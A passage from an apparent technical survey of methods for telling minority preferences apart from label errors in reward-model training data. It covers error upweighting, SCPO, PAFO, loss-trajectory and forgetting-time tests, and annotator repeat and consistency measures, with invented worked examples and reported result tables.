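The table gives results averaged over the seven countries, using a small global model from the OpenAssistant project. The second column is the new model's accuracy on test pairs that the global model misranks, which is how often the new model reverses the global model's ranking when the country's annotators also did. The third column, calculated here from the published accuracies, is how often the new model reverses that ranking when the annotators agreed with it.

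| Training method | Accuracy on all test pairs | Departs when annotators departed | Departs when annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model, no further training | 58.6% | 0% | 0% |
| All of the country's pairs, equal weight | 62.1% | 27% | 13% |
| Misranked pairs only | 46.9% | 63% | 64% |
| All pairs, large disagreements emphasised | 56.6% | 47% | 36% |
| All pairs, large disagreements discounted | 61.1% | 18% | 8% |
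| SCPO, default settings | 62.7% | 41% | 22% |
| SCPO, tuned settings | 63.4% | 29% | 12% |

A model trained only on misranked pairs reversed the global model's choice nearly two thirds of the time, whether or not the country's annotators had reversed it. It had learned to contradict the global model but almost nothing about when the country's preferences differ. A developer who tested it only on misranked pairs would see 63% accuracy, which would look like a success.

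Emphasising large disagreements had a similar but milder effect. Compared with equal weighting, accuracy on misranked pairs rose by 19 points, but overall accuracy for the country fell by 5.5 points. The extra weight made results worse on average for the people it was meant to help, because they share many preferences with everyone else.

SCPO's combination of selection and discounting did better. With the default settings, its model differed from the global model 19 points more often when the annotators had also differed from it than when they had not, compared with 14 points for equal weighting. A version of SCPO that kept 58% of the pairs reached 63.7% overall, while a random selection of the same size reached 60.3%. Selecting pairs by error therefore helped once the method limited the influence of the largest errors.

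The advantage was less clear with Tülu-3-8B, a stronger global model. Equal weighting scored 62.9%, discounting alone 63.0% and default SCPO 61.4%, while training only on misranked pairs scored 39.1%. The country-level results also come from few people. Countries needed more than 20 respondents to qualify, and 15% of each country's users formed the test set, so a country near the minimum would have had about three test users.

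### What a known group protects against

In a mixed pool, the majority's errors can outnumber those from a small minority. Knowing the group helps because it keeps the majority's errors out of the error set, so each selected label at least comes from someone in the group the developer wants to serve.

Suppose 20% of a country's pairs are distinctive, meaning they express a preference that differs from the global one, and 18% of the labels on the remaining pairs are flipped. At the error rates from the worked example of 10,000 pairs, the global model misranks 60% of the distinctive pairs, 90% of the flipped ones and 5% of the rest. Distinctive pairs then make up 42% of the selected set, well above the 13% in the mixed pool, but flipped labels still make up 46%.

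Even when the annotators' group is known, the misranked pairs contain other kinds of noise. Some will be near-ties, and on others the global model will be wrong by everyone's standards. The OpenAssistant model probably made many such mistakes, since it agreed with the seven countries' annotators on only 58.6% of pairs. People within a country also disagree with each other, so a pair may reflect one person's taste. Oh and colleagues themselves warn that countries are not uniform and that disagreement with a global model does not by itself identify an authentic cultural value.

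SCPO discounts labels on the assumption that the further a label is from the global model's prediction, the less likely it is to express a real preference. That is plausible for careless clicks on easy pairs. But if most people firmly prefer A and a small community firmly prefers B, the community's labels will also be far from the prediction, and SCPO will discount them most. Oh, Deepak and colleagues regard limiting extreme preferences as a safeguard against harmful content. The experiment does not show how many of the discounted labels annotators would have stood by.

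### Using group labels throughout training

The training data in *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) records each user's group, so the method doesn't need errors to find the minority. The reward model also receives the user's identity and past choices, which lets it score the same response differently for different people.

The experiments test the approach on two datasets. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences are least common. In DSP, each user is assigned one of five preference types. Three are minority types with 5% of users each, and the two majority types have 25% and 60%.

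PAFO first trains a reward model on everyone, then trains a copy further on each minority group to create a specialist. A final model learns to reproduce the score gap of the right specialist for each pair, while also fitting the original labels. It needs group labels during training but not afterwards. The comparison included a simpler method that just gives minority pairs more weight:

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
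|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised reward model | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalised, minority pairs upweighted | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Personalised, then trained only on the minority | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The ordinary model's 31.5% on the DSP minority is well below chance, as expected when a single score follows the majority and the minority often wants the opposite. Personalisation accounted for most of the improvement, adding 38 points for that minority with almost no loss for the majority. Upweighting by known group then added 3 points on each dataset but lowered the DSP majority's result by 2 points, a loss that PAFO avoided.

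These results support giving a minority more weight when the developer knows who belongs to it and the model can score responses differently for different people. The experiments didn't test whether a developer can identify the minority from the model's errors. They also provide little evidence about annotator mistakes, because the researchers constructed the user populations and did not add wrong labels.

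### The missing experiment

None of these studies applies JTT-style upweighting to a reward model trained on a mixed pool of annotators and then measures the result for a known minority. The closest test is the opposite weighting in the SCPO experiments, which gives a reward model's errors more weight and measures accuracy by country. However, it uses one country's pairs at a time, so it can't show whether a developer could have identified that country from the errors. The *FocalPO* ablation uses a mixed dataset but has no minority to measure. *PAFO* does measure one, but it selects by group label rather than by error.

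PRISM has most of what the missing experiment would require. Researchers could pool the pairs from all countries, hide the country labels, train a reward model, and then train again with the misranked pairs weighted several times as heavily. They could then restore the labels to see which countries the misranked pairs came from and how accuracy changed for each country.

Two comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. In one, the researchers would replace each pair in the error set with a random pair from the same country, as in the original JTT experiments on Waterbirds. If accuracy for small countries stayed the same, the benefit would come from giving those countries more weight, and the particular errors would not matter. In the other, they would flip a further 10% or 20% of the training labels at random. Given the error rates in the worked example, the minority's share of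 the error set should fall as the flip rate rises.

The test labels would need more checking than PRISM alone provides. If the same annotators judged the test pairs again some weeks later, researchers could measure minority accuracy on the choices the annotators had confirmed. Otherwise, a model that had learned to reproduce the mistakes of one country's annotators might appear to serve that country better.

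## Loss trajectories as a test for wrong labels

JTT builds its error set from one snapshot of the first model, and a pair with a flipped label can have the same loss in that snapshot as a pair that records a minority preference. Their losses may still have changed differently earlier in training. A loss trajectory records a pair's loss, or whether the model ranks it correctly, at many points during training. Researchers first used trajectories to look for wrong labels in image and text data, and some now use them on preference pairs.

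### Why models learn wrong labels late

In an example set of 1,000 similar pairs, 820 labels favour the more accurate response and 180 are flipped. Before training, every score gap is zero and each label has a pull of 0.5. The 820 correct labels pull the model towards accuracy with a combined strength of 410, and the 180 flipped labels pull it the other way with a strength of 90. The model therefore starts to reward accuracy, and its loss on the flipped labels rises.

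The two sides balance at a gap of about 1.52, as in the careless population. After that, the model can reduce its loss further only by using details that distinguish one pair from the others, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. Each detail helps with a single pair, so the model memorises flipped labels slowly. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) cites several earlier studies in which networks learned correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones.

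But late learning alone is a weak sign of a wrong label, because models also learn valid patterns late if the patterns are rare. If only ten pairs in a dataset concern beekeeping, the model has few labels from which to learn what a good answer about beekeeping looks like.

### How researchers measure a trajectory

Suppose a developer splits a dataset in half, trains a reward model on the first half for several epochs (passes over the data), and checks every pair after each epoch. At each check, the model gives a pair's label a probability p, based on the score gap d, and ranks the pair correctly if p is above 0.5. The main measures are:

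- **First-split learning time:** the earliest epoch from which the model ranks the pair correctly at every later check.
- **Number of forgetting events:** how many times the pair goes from correct to misranked between one check and the next.
- **Mean confidence:** the average of p over all checks.
- **Variability:** the standard deviation of p over all checks.
- **Area under the margin:** the average of d over all checks. With more than two classes, d is the score of the given label minus the highest score of any other label.
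- **Second-split forgetting time:** the developer continues training the same model on the second half only, and records the earliest epoch from which it misranks the original pair at every later check.

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) introduced a map that plots each example in a dataset by its mean confidence and variability. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) describes the map's three regions. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability. Hard examples have low confidence and low variability, and their labels are often wrong. Ambiguous examples have high variability because the model's predictions for them keep changing during training.

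The two probabilities for a preference pair add up to 1. Reversing the label therefore turns a mean confidence of 0.2 into 0.8 but leaves the variability unchanged, so variability can't indicate which response the label should favour.

### Three invented pairs

The table follows three invented pairs through six epochs of training on the half of the data that contains them, then six on the other half. One pair has a flipped label, one fits a pattern found in a small group of pairs, and one is a near-tie.

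| | Flipped label | Minority pattern | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| p during first-half training | 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.15, 0.25, 0.60, 0.85 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.55, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 |
| p during second-half training | 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.55, 0.45, 0.55, 0.45 |
| First-split learning time | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 0 | 2 |
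| Mean confidence | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Variability | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Area under the margin | −0.59 | −0.59 | 0.21 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 2 | Not forgotten | 6 |

Learning time is the same for all three pairs. The other first-half measures identify the near-tie but barely distinguish the flipped label from the minority pattern. Only the second-split forgetting time separates those two. It is less informative about the near-tie because the model's prediction for that pair keeps crossing 0.5. If training had stopped one epoch earlier, the near-tie would not have counted as forgotten.

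The results also depend on how long the first stage lasts. After three epochs, the flipped label has a mean confidence of 0.18 and a variability of 0.08, which would put it among the hard examples on the map. By the sixth epoch the model has memorised it, and its high variability makes it look ambiguous.

These numbers are based on the assumption that the second half of the data does little to contradict the minority pattern. For real preference data, the usefulness of forgetting time depends on whether that assumption holds.

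### Forgetting on a second half of the data

Maini and colleagues tested forgetting time mainly on image datasets. They split each training set in half and gave a random wrong label to 10% of the examples in each half. They trained a network on the first half until it predicted every assigned label, including the wrong ones. They then trained it on the second half with the same settings, while recording which first-half labels it stopped predicting.

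They scored each measure by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and Imagenette contains larger photographs in 10 classes.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
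| First-split learning time | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 |
| Number of epochs classified correctly | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Mean confidence | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 |
| Forgetting events | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.781 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

In their introduction, Maini and colleagues compare forgetting time's score of 0.94 on CIFAR-10 with scores of 0.58 to 0.90 for first-split measures. That range leaves out mean confidence, which scored slightly higher than forgetting time, at 0.947. On CIFAR-100, counting the epochs in which the network was right also beat forgetting time. Forgetting events did badly, and the researchers suggest this is because networks learn wrong labels so late that they have little time to forget them.

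Even an AUC of 0.94 leaves many false alarms when only 10% of labels are wrong. If the scores of correct and wrong labels followed bell curves of equal width, flagging the most suspicious tenth of the data would catch about two thirds of the wrong labels. About a third of the flagged examples would have correct labels.

The stronger argument for forgetting time is that it depends less on how rare an example is. To test this, Maini and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20, each with five subgroups of about 32 to 500 images. Over 20 random versions of the dataset, the network learned small subgroups much later than large ones, but how soon it forgot them was only weakly related to their size.

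On CIFAR-10 with wrong labels added, dropping the training examples that the network forgot soonest improved test accuracy, while dropping the ones it learned last did little better than dropping examples at random. When no wrong labels were added, dropping the late-learned examples was worse than dropping examples at random, which suggests that they included rare but useful cases.

The experiment on CIFAR-100 subgroups included no wrong labels, so the direct comparison of rare and mislabelled examples comes from synthetic data with ten classes, in which each rare group had only a handful of examples. The model forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare examples slowly. It never forgot "complex" examples, which came from common groups with a weaker signal.

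Maini and colleagues explain the difference with a proof for linear models. Training on the second half changes the score of an old example according to how closely it resembles the new ones and whether their labels agree. A mislabelled example from a common group resembles many new examples with the opposite label, which together push the model towards the true label. A rare example resembles none of them, so its score only drifts. After unlimited training, the model would reverse its prediction on the mislabelled example and guess at random on the rare one. The proof assumes that the second half contains no wrong labels or rare examples, and that different groups share no features.

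Using forgetting time to find wrong labels can still flag useful examples as errors. When a network learned to tell horses from airplanes, the examples it forgot soonest included airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. Their labels were right, but the network was using the background as a shortcut. In preference data, the equivalent would be pairs that conflict with a shortcut, such as those in which the shorter response won. A developer who deleted the pairs that a reward model forgot soonest could remove the ones that teach it not to reward length.

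### Wrong labels in rare groups

In the synthetic experiment, all the wrong labels were in common groups. In an appendix, Maini and colleagues repeated it with wrong labels in rare groups. The model learned these wrong labels about as late as before, but it forgot them about as slowly as correctly labelled rare examples. By the end of training, it had generally not reversed its predictions on them.

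The proof suggests why. A model forgets a wrong label when it learns from similar examples with the right one, and a rare group has almost no such examples. Slow forgetting therefore does not prove that a label is correct, since the rest of the data may contain no evidence either way.

This matters for methods that try to help neglected groups, because pairs from those groups are often rare. Suppose only three pairs in a dataset concern land rights in Sabah, and one of the three labels is a misclick. The reward model would forget all three slowly. If the developer then gave slowly forgotten pairs six times the usual weight, a third of the extra weight would go to the misclick. The appendix result comes from synthetic data alone, and the smallest CIFAR-100 subgroups were several times larger than the rare groups in that data. It is therefore unclear how small a real group must be before forgetting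 time stops working as a test for wrong labels.

The opposite mistake can happen when a minority judges common kinds of pairs. If 20% of people prefer the short answer to an everyday question, the second half contains about four opposing labels for each one that agrees with them. With enough training, the model will forget the minority's labels just as it forgets misclicks.

| Reason for the label | Many similar pairs in the second half | Almost no similar pairs |
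|---|---|---|
| Majority preference | Model keeps it | Model forgets it slowly |
| Label error | Model forgets it quickly | Model forgets it slowly |
| Minority preference | Model forgets it quickly | Model forgets it slowly |

Maini and colleagues' rare examples were correctly labeled and had features of their own, so no examples in the second half of the data contradicted them. But many minority preferences concern the same kinds of pairs that the majority judges, so the majority's labels in the second half constantly contradict them.

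### Robust, ambiguous and non-robust preference pairs

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, applied trajectory measures to reward models. For each pair, they computed the mean and variance of the Bradley-Terry loss over several epochs, and how often the model ranked the pair correctly. Most pairs had a low mean loss, and the researchers called these robust. Non-robust pairs had high loss and low accuracy. Ambiguous pairs had widely varying loss and accuracy close to chance. When the researchers read some of the ambiguous pairs, they found ones that people would also struggle to rank.

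They then trained reward models on each type of pair and used those reward models to train language models. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with reference answers. The table leaves out ties.

| Pairs used for the reward model | Helpfulness: won | Helpfulness: lost | Harmlessness: won | Harmlessness: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 40.7% | 21.6% | 64.3% | 17.7% |
| Full dataset | 32.0% | 25.0% | 40.3% | 20.7% |
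| Non-robust | 20.3% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 20.0% |
| Ambiguous | 25.3% | 47.4% | 23.3% | 18.0% |

The researchers conclude that both non-robust and ambiguous pairs are noise. The results support leaving both out if the goal is a high rating from GPT-4, but they don't suggest that most non-robust labels are wrong. If they were, training on them should have done more harm than training on ambiguous pairs, whose labels are close to random. But the ambiguous pairs produced the worse balance of wins and losses on both datasets. Many non-robust labels probably contain usable information, and some may be minority preferences.

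*Learning Credal Ensembles* treated consistently high loss as a sign of the minority, so it would give more weight to pairs that Zhang, Jing and colleagues would discard. Neither paper tested its interpretation on annotators whose preferences the researchers had confirmed.

### Two reward models that check each other

Collaborative reward modeling, a method from Zhang, Jing and colleagues, trains two reward models. At the start of each epoch, it sorts the pairs from easy to hard by score gap. Within each batch, each model selects the pairs on which it has the lowest loss, and the other model trains on those. With 40% of labels flipped, for example, each model selects 70% of the batch for the other. The exchange is meant to prevent a model from discarding every label that contradicts its own early mistakes.

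The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, after training on HH-RLHF with added random flips.

| Method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model, pairs sorted from easy to hard, no filtering | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| One model that filters by its own loss | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Two models that filter for each other | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

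Filtering by a model's own loss did worse than sorting the pairs without filtering them, so the second model matters. The second model improved detection of flipped labels less than it improved accuracy. With 40% of labels flipped, 83% of the pairs in the highest-loss 40% had flipped labels, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model.

A second model does little to protect a minority, because both models learn from the same labels and will tend to reject the same unusual ones. The method also discards 20% of each batch even when nobody has added any flips. In the example of 10,000 pairs, dropping the 2,000 pairs with the highest loss would remove about 270 of the 500 minority pairs, if misranked minority pairs had losses typical of all misranked pairs.

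### How flipped labels come to dominate late training

In the 1,000 pairs from the start of this section, the 180 flipped labels' share of the total pull on the model depends on when the snapshot is taken. At first they supply 18%, and when the gap reaches 1.52 they supply half. If the model then memorises details that raise the gap to 3 on the correct labels but leave it unchanged on the flipped ones, the flipped labels supply 79%. The figures would be the same if the 180 labels came from a stable minority.

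Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, reach a similar conclusion for DPO with uniformly random flips. Their method gives less weight to individual tokens (word fragments) when the rejected response's token looks unexpectedly likely compared with the chosen one's. They show that these weights are guaranteed to bring the gradient closer to the clean-label gradient if the flip rate exceeds the average probability that the model gives to the wrong order of the two responses. That probability is 0.5 at the start, so the condition fails for any flip rate below 50%, and reducing weights would remove more signal than noise. The condition holds later in training, once the model separates most pairs clearly, and they note that DPO tends to memorise flipped labels in this phase. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not measure the share of the gradient that came from flipped labels.

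Their one test of trajectories was discouraging for ordinary training. They took 128 pairs from HH-RLHF and split them into two equal groups by how clearly a small language model already separated the responses. A reward model agreed with the original label on 82.8% of the clear pairs but only 59.4% of the others. Yet over 30 steps of ordinary DPO, the two groups' average losses fell almost identically. With so few pairs, the model could probably memorise each one without first learning any shared pattern, which would remove the difference in timing that trajectory measures rely on. The test also grouped pairs by clarity rather than by whether their labels were correct or flipped.

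Label errors are harder to handle when they cluster on pairs with similar rewards than when they are random. At 40% noise, *PORT* scored 0.53 on a safety measure when the flips were random and 0.49 when they fell mostly on such pairs. The two other noise-handling methods in the comparison also scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower with clustered flips, while plain DPO scored 0.38 in both cases.

### When the reward model trains for one epoch

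Most trajectory measures need several passes over the data (epochs), but developers often train reward models for only one. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried longer schedules for a reward model with 72 billion parameters and found that one epoch worked best. *Command A* (2025) found that its reward models memorised so heavily that performance collapsed in the second epoch. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also calls one epoch common practice, but lists several recent projects that got strong results with two or more.

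A reward model trained for one epoch trains on each pair only once, so it has no learning time to record. Forgetting time also can't be measured for pairs the model never learned. The ten reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF still misranked about a quarter of their training pairs on average, and a developer would most want to examine those pairs.

The simplest replacement is held-out loss, the loss on a pair that the model has not trained on, which Gao and colleagues used to rank pairs by difficulty. In one-epoch training, the loss just before the model updates on a pair is a held-out loss and requires no extra computation, though a barely trained model scores the pairs early in the epoch. Held-out loss avoids the effect of memorisation, but it does not distinguish a flipped label from a minority preference when both contradict the same majority.

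Developers can recover some of the trajectory by scoring pairs several times within the epoch. *Dataset Cartography* notes that its measures can be computed over training steps instead of epochs, and *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) recorded confidence on 60,000 examples every half epoch. Scoring a pair takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so scoring a whole dataset ten times would take more than three times the computation of the single training epoch. Scoring a random sample of pairs would take less. The most informative comparison may be between the scores before and after the model trains on a pair. A steady rise in confidence beforehand would mean that other pairs support the label, while a sudden jump afterwards would suggest memorisation.

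One epoch may still be too short. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch while a small network learned how much weight each pair should get. The small network saw only the current rewards of the two responses. It learned weights that made the main model's preferences stay the same when the researchers translated the prompt into Chinese and back. The average weights were:

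| Data and flip rate | Unflipped pairs | Flipped pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| TL;DR, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| HH-RLHF, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| HH-RLHF, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Qu and colleagues suggest that one epoch may be too short to separate the two kinds of pair at the highest noise level. Existing errors in HH-RLHF could also explain the last row. If a quarter of its original labels were wrong, flipping 40% at random would leave 45% wrong, which is close to chance. Qu and colleagues describe another method, MetaPO, as learning weights from how a pair's score gap evolves and fluctuates during training, which is closer to a trajectory test.

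A developer could also train a separate model just for diagnosis. Because nobody would use it as a reward model afterwards, it could memorise the first half of the data over many epochs and then train on the second half. A small model might be good enough. In Maini and colleagues' image experiments, forgetting times had a correlation of only 0.63 between network designs, but 0.85 among the examples that the networks forgot soonest. Forgetting time also still distinguished wrong labels from correct ones with Adam, a training algorithm widely used for language models, even though networks trained with Adam learned both kinds of label at about the same time.

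The test depends on the learning rate in the second stage. With a very low rate, the network forgot almost nothing, and Maini and colleagues warn that a very high one can make it forget everything. They also applied the test to text by training a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They list ten of the examples it forgot soonest, and all ten had plainly wrong labels, including "Lacks depth" marked as positive. However, preference pairs often lack the kind of clear answer that film reviews usually have.

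*Command A*'s reward model already trains in two stages on different data. The first stage uses about 4 million lower-quality pairs that an ensemble of reward models relabelled, and the second uses about 350,000 high-quality pairs. Scoring the first-stage pairs during the second stage would show which labels the better data contradicts. But most of the first-stage labels came from models, so the test would mainly find the ensemble's mistakes.

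### What a trajectory depends on

If two annotators both choose B on the same pair, one by misclicking and the other because they prefer it, their labels have identical loss trajectories. More epochs or a better model would not help, because no test on anonymous labels can distinguish a population that labels carelessly from one whose members disagree.

Near-ties impose another limit, even when the only question is whether a label is flipped. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* considers a developer who knows the true score gap d for a pair and has one label, which is as likely to be flipped as not. The lowest possible chance of misjudging that label is

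1 / (1 + e^|d|).

This is 50% for an exact tie, 27% for a gap of 1, 12% for a gap of 2 and 2% for a gap of 4. The developer can't do better because, under the Bradley-Terry model, people sometimes choose the response that most others reject, and such a choice looks the same as a flipped label. Finding every flipped label among n pairs requires gaps of about log n. For 10,000 pairs that is 9.2, a gap at which people would choose the less popular response only about once in 10,000 comparisons. A trajectory comes from a model that has to estimate the gaps, so a developer can't identify flips more accurately with it than by knowing the gaps.

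Loss trajectories can separate a minority from errors only when the minority's pairs share features that the majority's pairs lack. If people from Sabah provide most of the labels on prompts about Sabah, their preferences are the majority view on those prompts. A reward model can learn the pattern from the topic, and a second half of the data would reinforce it, while random errors on the same prompts would contradict it. Limiting weights to groups that a simple rule can describe relies on the same difference. A minority spread evenly across all topics has no such feature unless the model also receives information about the annotators.

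Errors can share features too. *Learning Where It Matters* tests noise that flips labels according to response length, so that the training data appear to favour shorter answers. If those flips outnumbered correct labels on a recognisable kind of pair, a reward model would learn the false pattern early. The model would also keep that pattern while training on a second half with the same flips, just as it would keep a real preference for short answers.

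## Agreement estimates as a test for stable minority views

More information from annotators can sometimes distinguish an error from a preference when the loss trajectory can't. The ways of collecting it differ in what they detect and how much they cost.

### What each kind of extra label adds

| Extra information | What it helps detect | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several annotators per pair | How evenly people split; isolated errors | Why they split | One full label per extra annotator |
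| Annotator identifiers | Tendencies that recur across a person's labels | Whether a tendency is a preference or a misunderstanding | No extra labels, but many labels per person and less privacy |
| Same-annotator repeats | Choices that people do not make again | Whether the person erred or was indifferent | One extra label per repeat, and a delay |
| A tie or abstain option | Near-ties | Whether people who do choose would choose the same way again | No extra labels, but fewer usable preferences |
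| Written reasons | Misreadings, ambiguous requests, different criteria | Whether the stated reason really drove the choice | Several minutes per label |

Repeating items adds little to the cost of labeling. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 10,000 labels cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. They advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but too few to rank careful annotators. If a person makes the same choice on 16 of 20 repeats, their true rate of consistency could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

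A tie option needs less data than repeats. For the same guarantee, the error bounds proved by Saravanan and colleagues require 16 times as many repeats as labels with an abstain option. Letting annotators give the reason for a tie also helps. The original annotators of HH-RLHF had to pick one response from each pair. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had three people relabel 160 of these pairs with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. On the harmlessness pairs, these three often chose "both are bad", mostly because both responses gave harmful advice.

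Repeat annotations and tie options both fail to detect a stable misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each will make the same choices if asked again next month, and only written reasons or interviews would show that they understood the word differently.

### Persistent disagreement in an invented dataset

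In an invented dataset, two annotators disagree on 30% of pairs, and one annotator who judges a pair twice gives different answers on 20%. By the repeat-label identity, the difference between these rates is half the persistent disagreement τ, so τ is 0.20. This 10-point difference is a third of the disagreement between annotators, and the other 20 points also appear when annotators are compared with themselves.

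That doesn't mean a third of the dissenting labels express a minority preference. To estimate that share, suppose that most annotators prefer A, a share s prefers B, and everyone picks the wrong response with the same probability e. Then

D_same = 2e(1 − e) and (1 − 2s)² = (1 − 2D_diff) / (1 − 2D_same),

where D_diff is the disagreement rate between annotators and D_same is the rate within one annotator. The table applies these formulas to three datasets with the same D_diff of 30%. In each of them, 18% of the labels favour B.

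| D_same | τ | Annotators who prefer B | Slip rate | Labels for B that come from people who prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 15% | 5% | 75% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 9% | 11% | 44% |
| 28% | 0.04 | 2% | 17% | 11% |

If a reward model misranked all the labels for B, JTT would select the same number of labels from each dataset. Three quarters of those labels would reflect a real preference for B in the first dataset, compared with about one in ten in the last.

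These estimates depend on there being two groups with equal slip rates. Disagreement rates of 30% and 20% would also arise if a third of annotators always chose at random and the rest chose A 97% of the time, in which case nobody would prefer B. Collecting a third label from each person would help distinguish the two explanations. With two groups, about 6.5% of annotators would choose B all three times, compared with 4.2% if a third of them chose at random. Detecting that difference would take several hundred sets of three labels.

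### How often people repeat their choices

Measured values of D_same are scarce because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, widely used preference datasets rarely ask the same person to judge the same output twice. One recent exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which examines whether people like answers that draw on a chatbot's memories of them. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%).

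| Original preference | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |

We would expect people to repeat strong preferences more often, and the researchers used only the strong ones to test their reward model. But with so few comparisons, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. If all 75 comparisons were independent, the true overall rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 77%. The real uncertainty is larger because ten people made seven or eight comparisons each.

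Some of the 24 changes that make up the other 32% may have been moves from a preference to a tie rather than reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same" and did so in 18% of the main study's judgements. In a forced choice, about half of the people who moved to a tie would have picked the same response again, so the 32% is probably higher than D_same would be for forced choices.

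The study also can't estimate persistent disagreement. Participants judged answers to their own questions, written with or without their personal information, so no second annotator judged the same pair and there is no D_diff to compare. The researchers had used a language model to select pairs with substantial differences, so the study does show that people can be inconsistent even when the responses clearly differ.

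### Measuring inconsistency without repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of a set of prompts. They used an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By that measure, people were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

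Neither figure is a test-retest rate. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved identical responses, and in 44 of those the response also came from the same chatbot. Some of these 44 are hard to explain as taste. For example, one annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But without a count of the identical items that people scored consistently, the 44 cases don't give a rate.

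In PluriHarms, the 673 comparisons come from just seven pairs of different prompts. The researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other in four of these pairs, and about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" differences were in the direction they expected. The three pairs they considered equivalent provide better evidence, with 16.7% of scores differing by more than 30 points. Even there, annotators may have had good reason to score the two wordings differently. Two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average scores of 79.6 and 64.7, so annotators as a group may not have considered them equivalent.

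### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

The best-known result in *Position* is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. It relies on a third measure, the inconsistency ratio, which also uses no repeats:

ratio = (variance of an annotator's scores within one theme) / (variance expected in a random set of that annotator's scores).

Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. The researchers then calculated the ratio for each theme on which an annotator had scored at least five prompts. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores vary as much within the theme as they do overall.

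Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median ratio. They repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded whether most of them gave a prompt a harm score above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, the majority label flipped for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so removing the less consistent half flipped about 11% of labels. The published 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts. Removing a random half of the annotators would also flip some close cases, and the researchers do not report that baseline.

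The mean harm score is 13.2 points higher in the more consistent half than in the less consistent half. They also report this difference as the effect of filtering, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

### Whether a consistency filter removes a minority

Less consistent annotators tended to give lower harm scores (the correlation between inconsistency ratio and mean harm score was −0.65), so a filter would mostly remove people who see less harm in the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias in unstable judgements, but the ratio can also be high for someone with a stable view. Suppose one annotator scores five privacy prompts 95, 100, 100, 95 and 100, and another scores them 20, 80, 40, 90 and 60. The second annotator is more permissive and has far more variable scores, but the variation may reflect differences in the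 prompts' severity, and the annotator might give the same scores a month later. The first annotator's scores hardly vary because they are all near the top of the scale.

In the same data, demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. A filter would therefore be unlikely to remove a whole demographic group, but it could still remove people who share an opinion.

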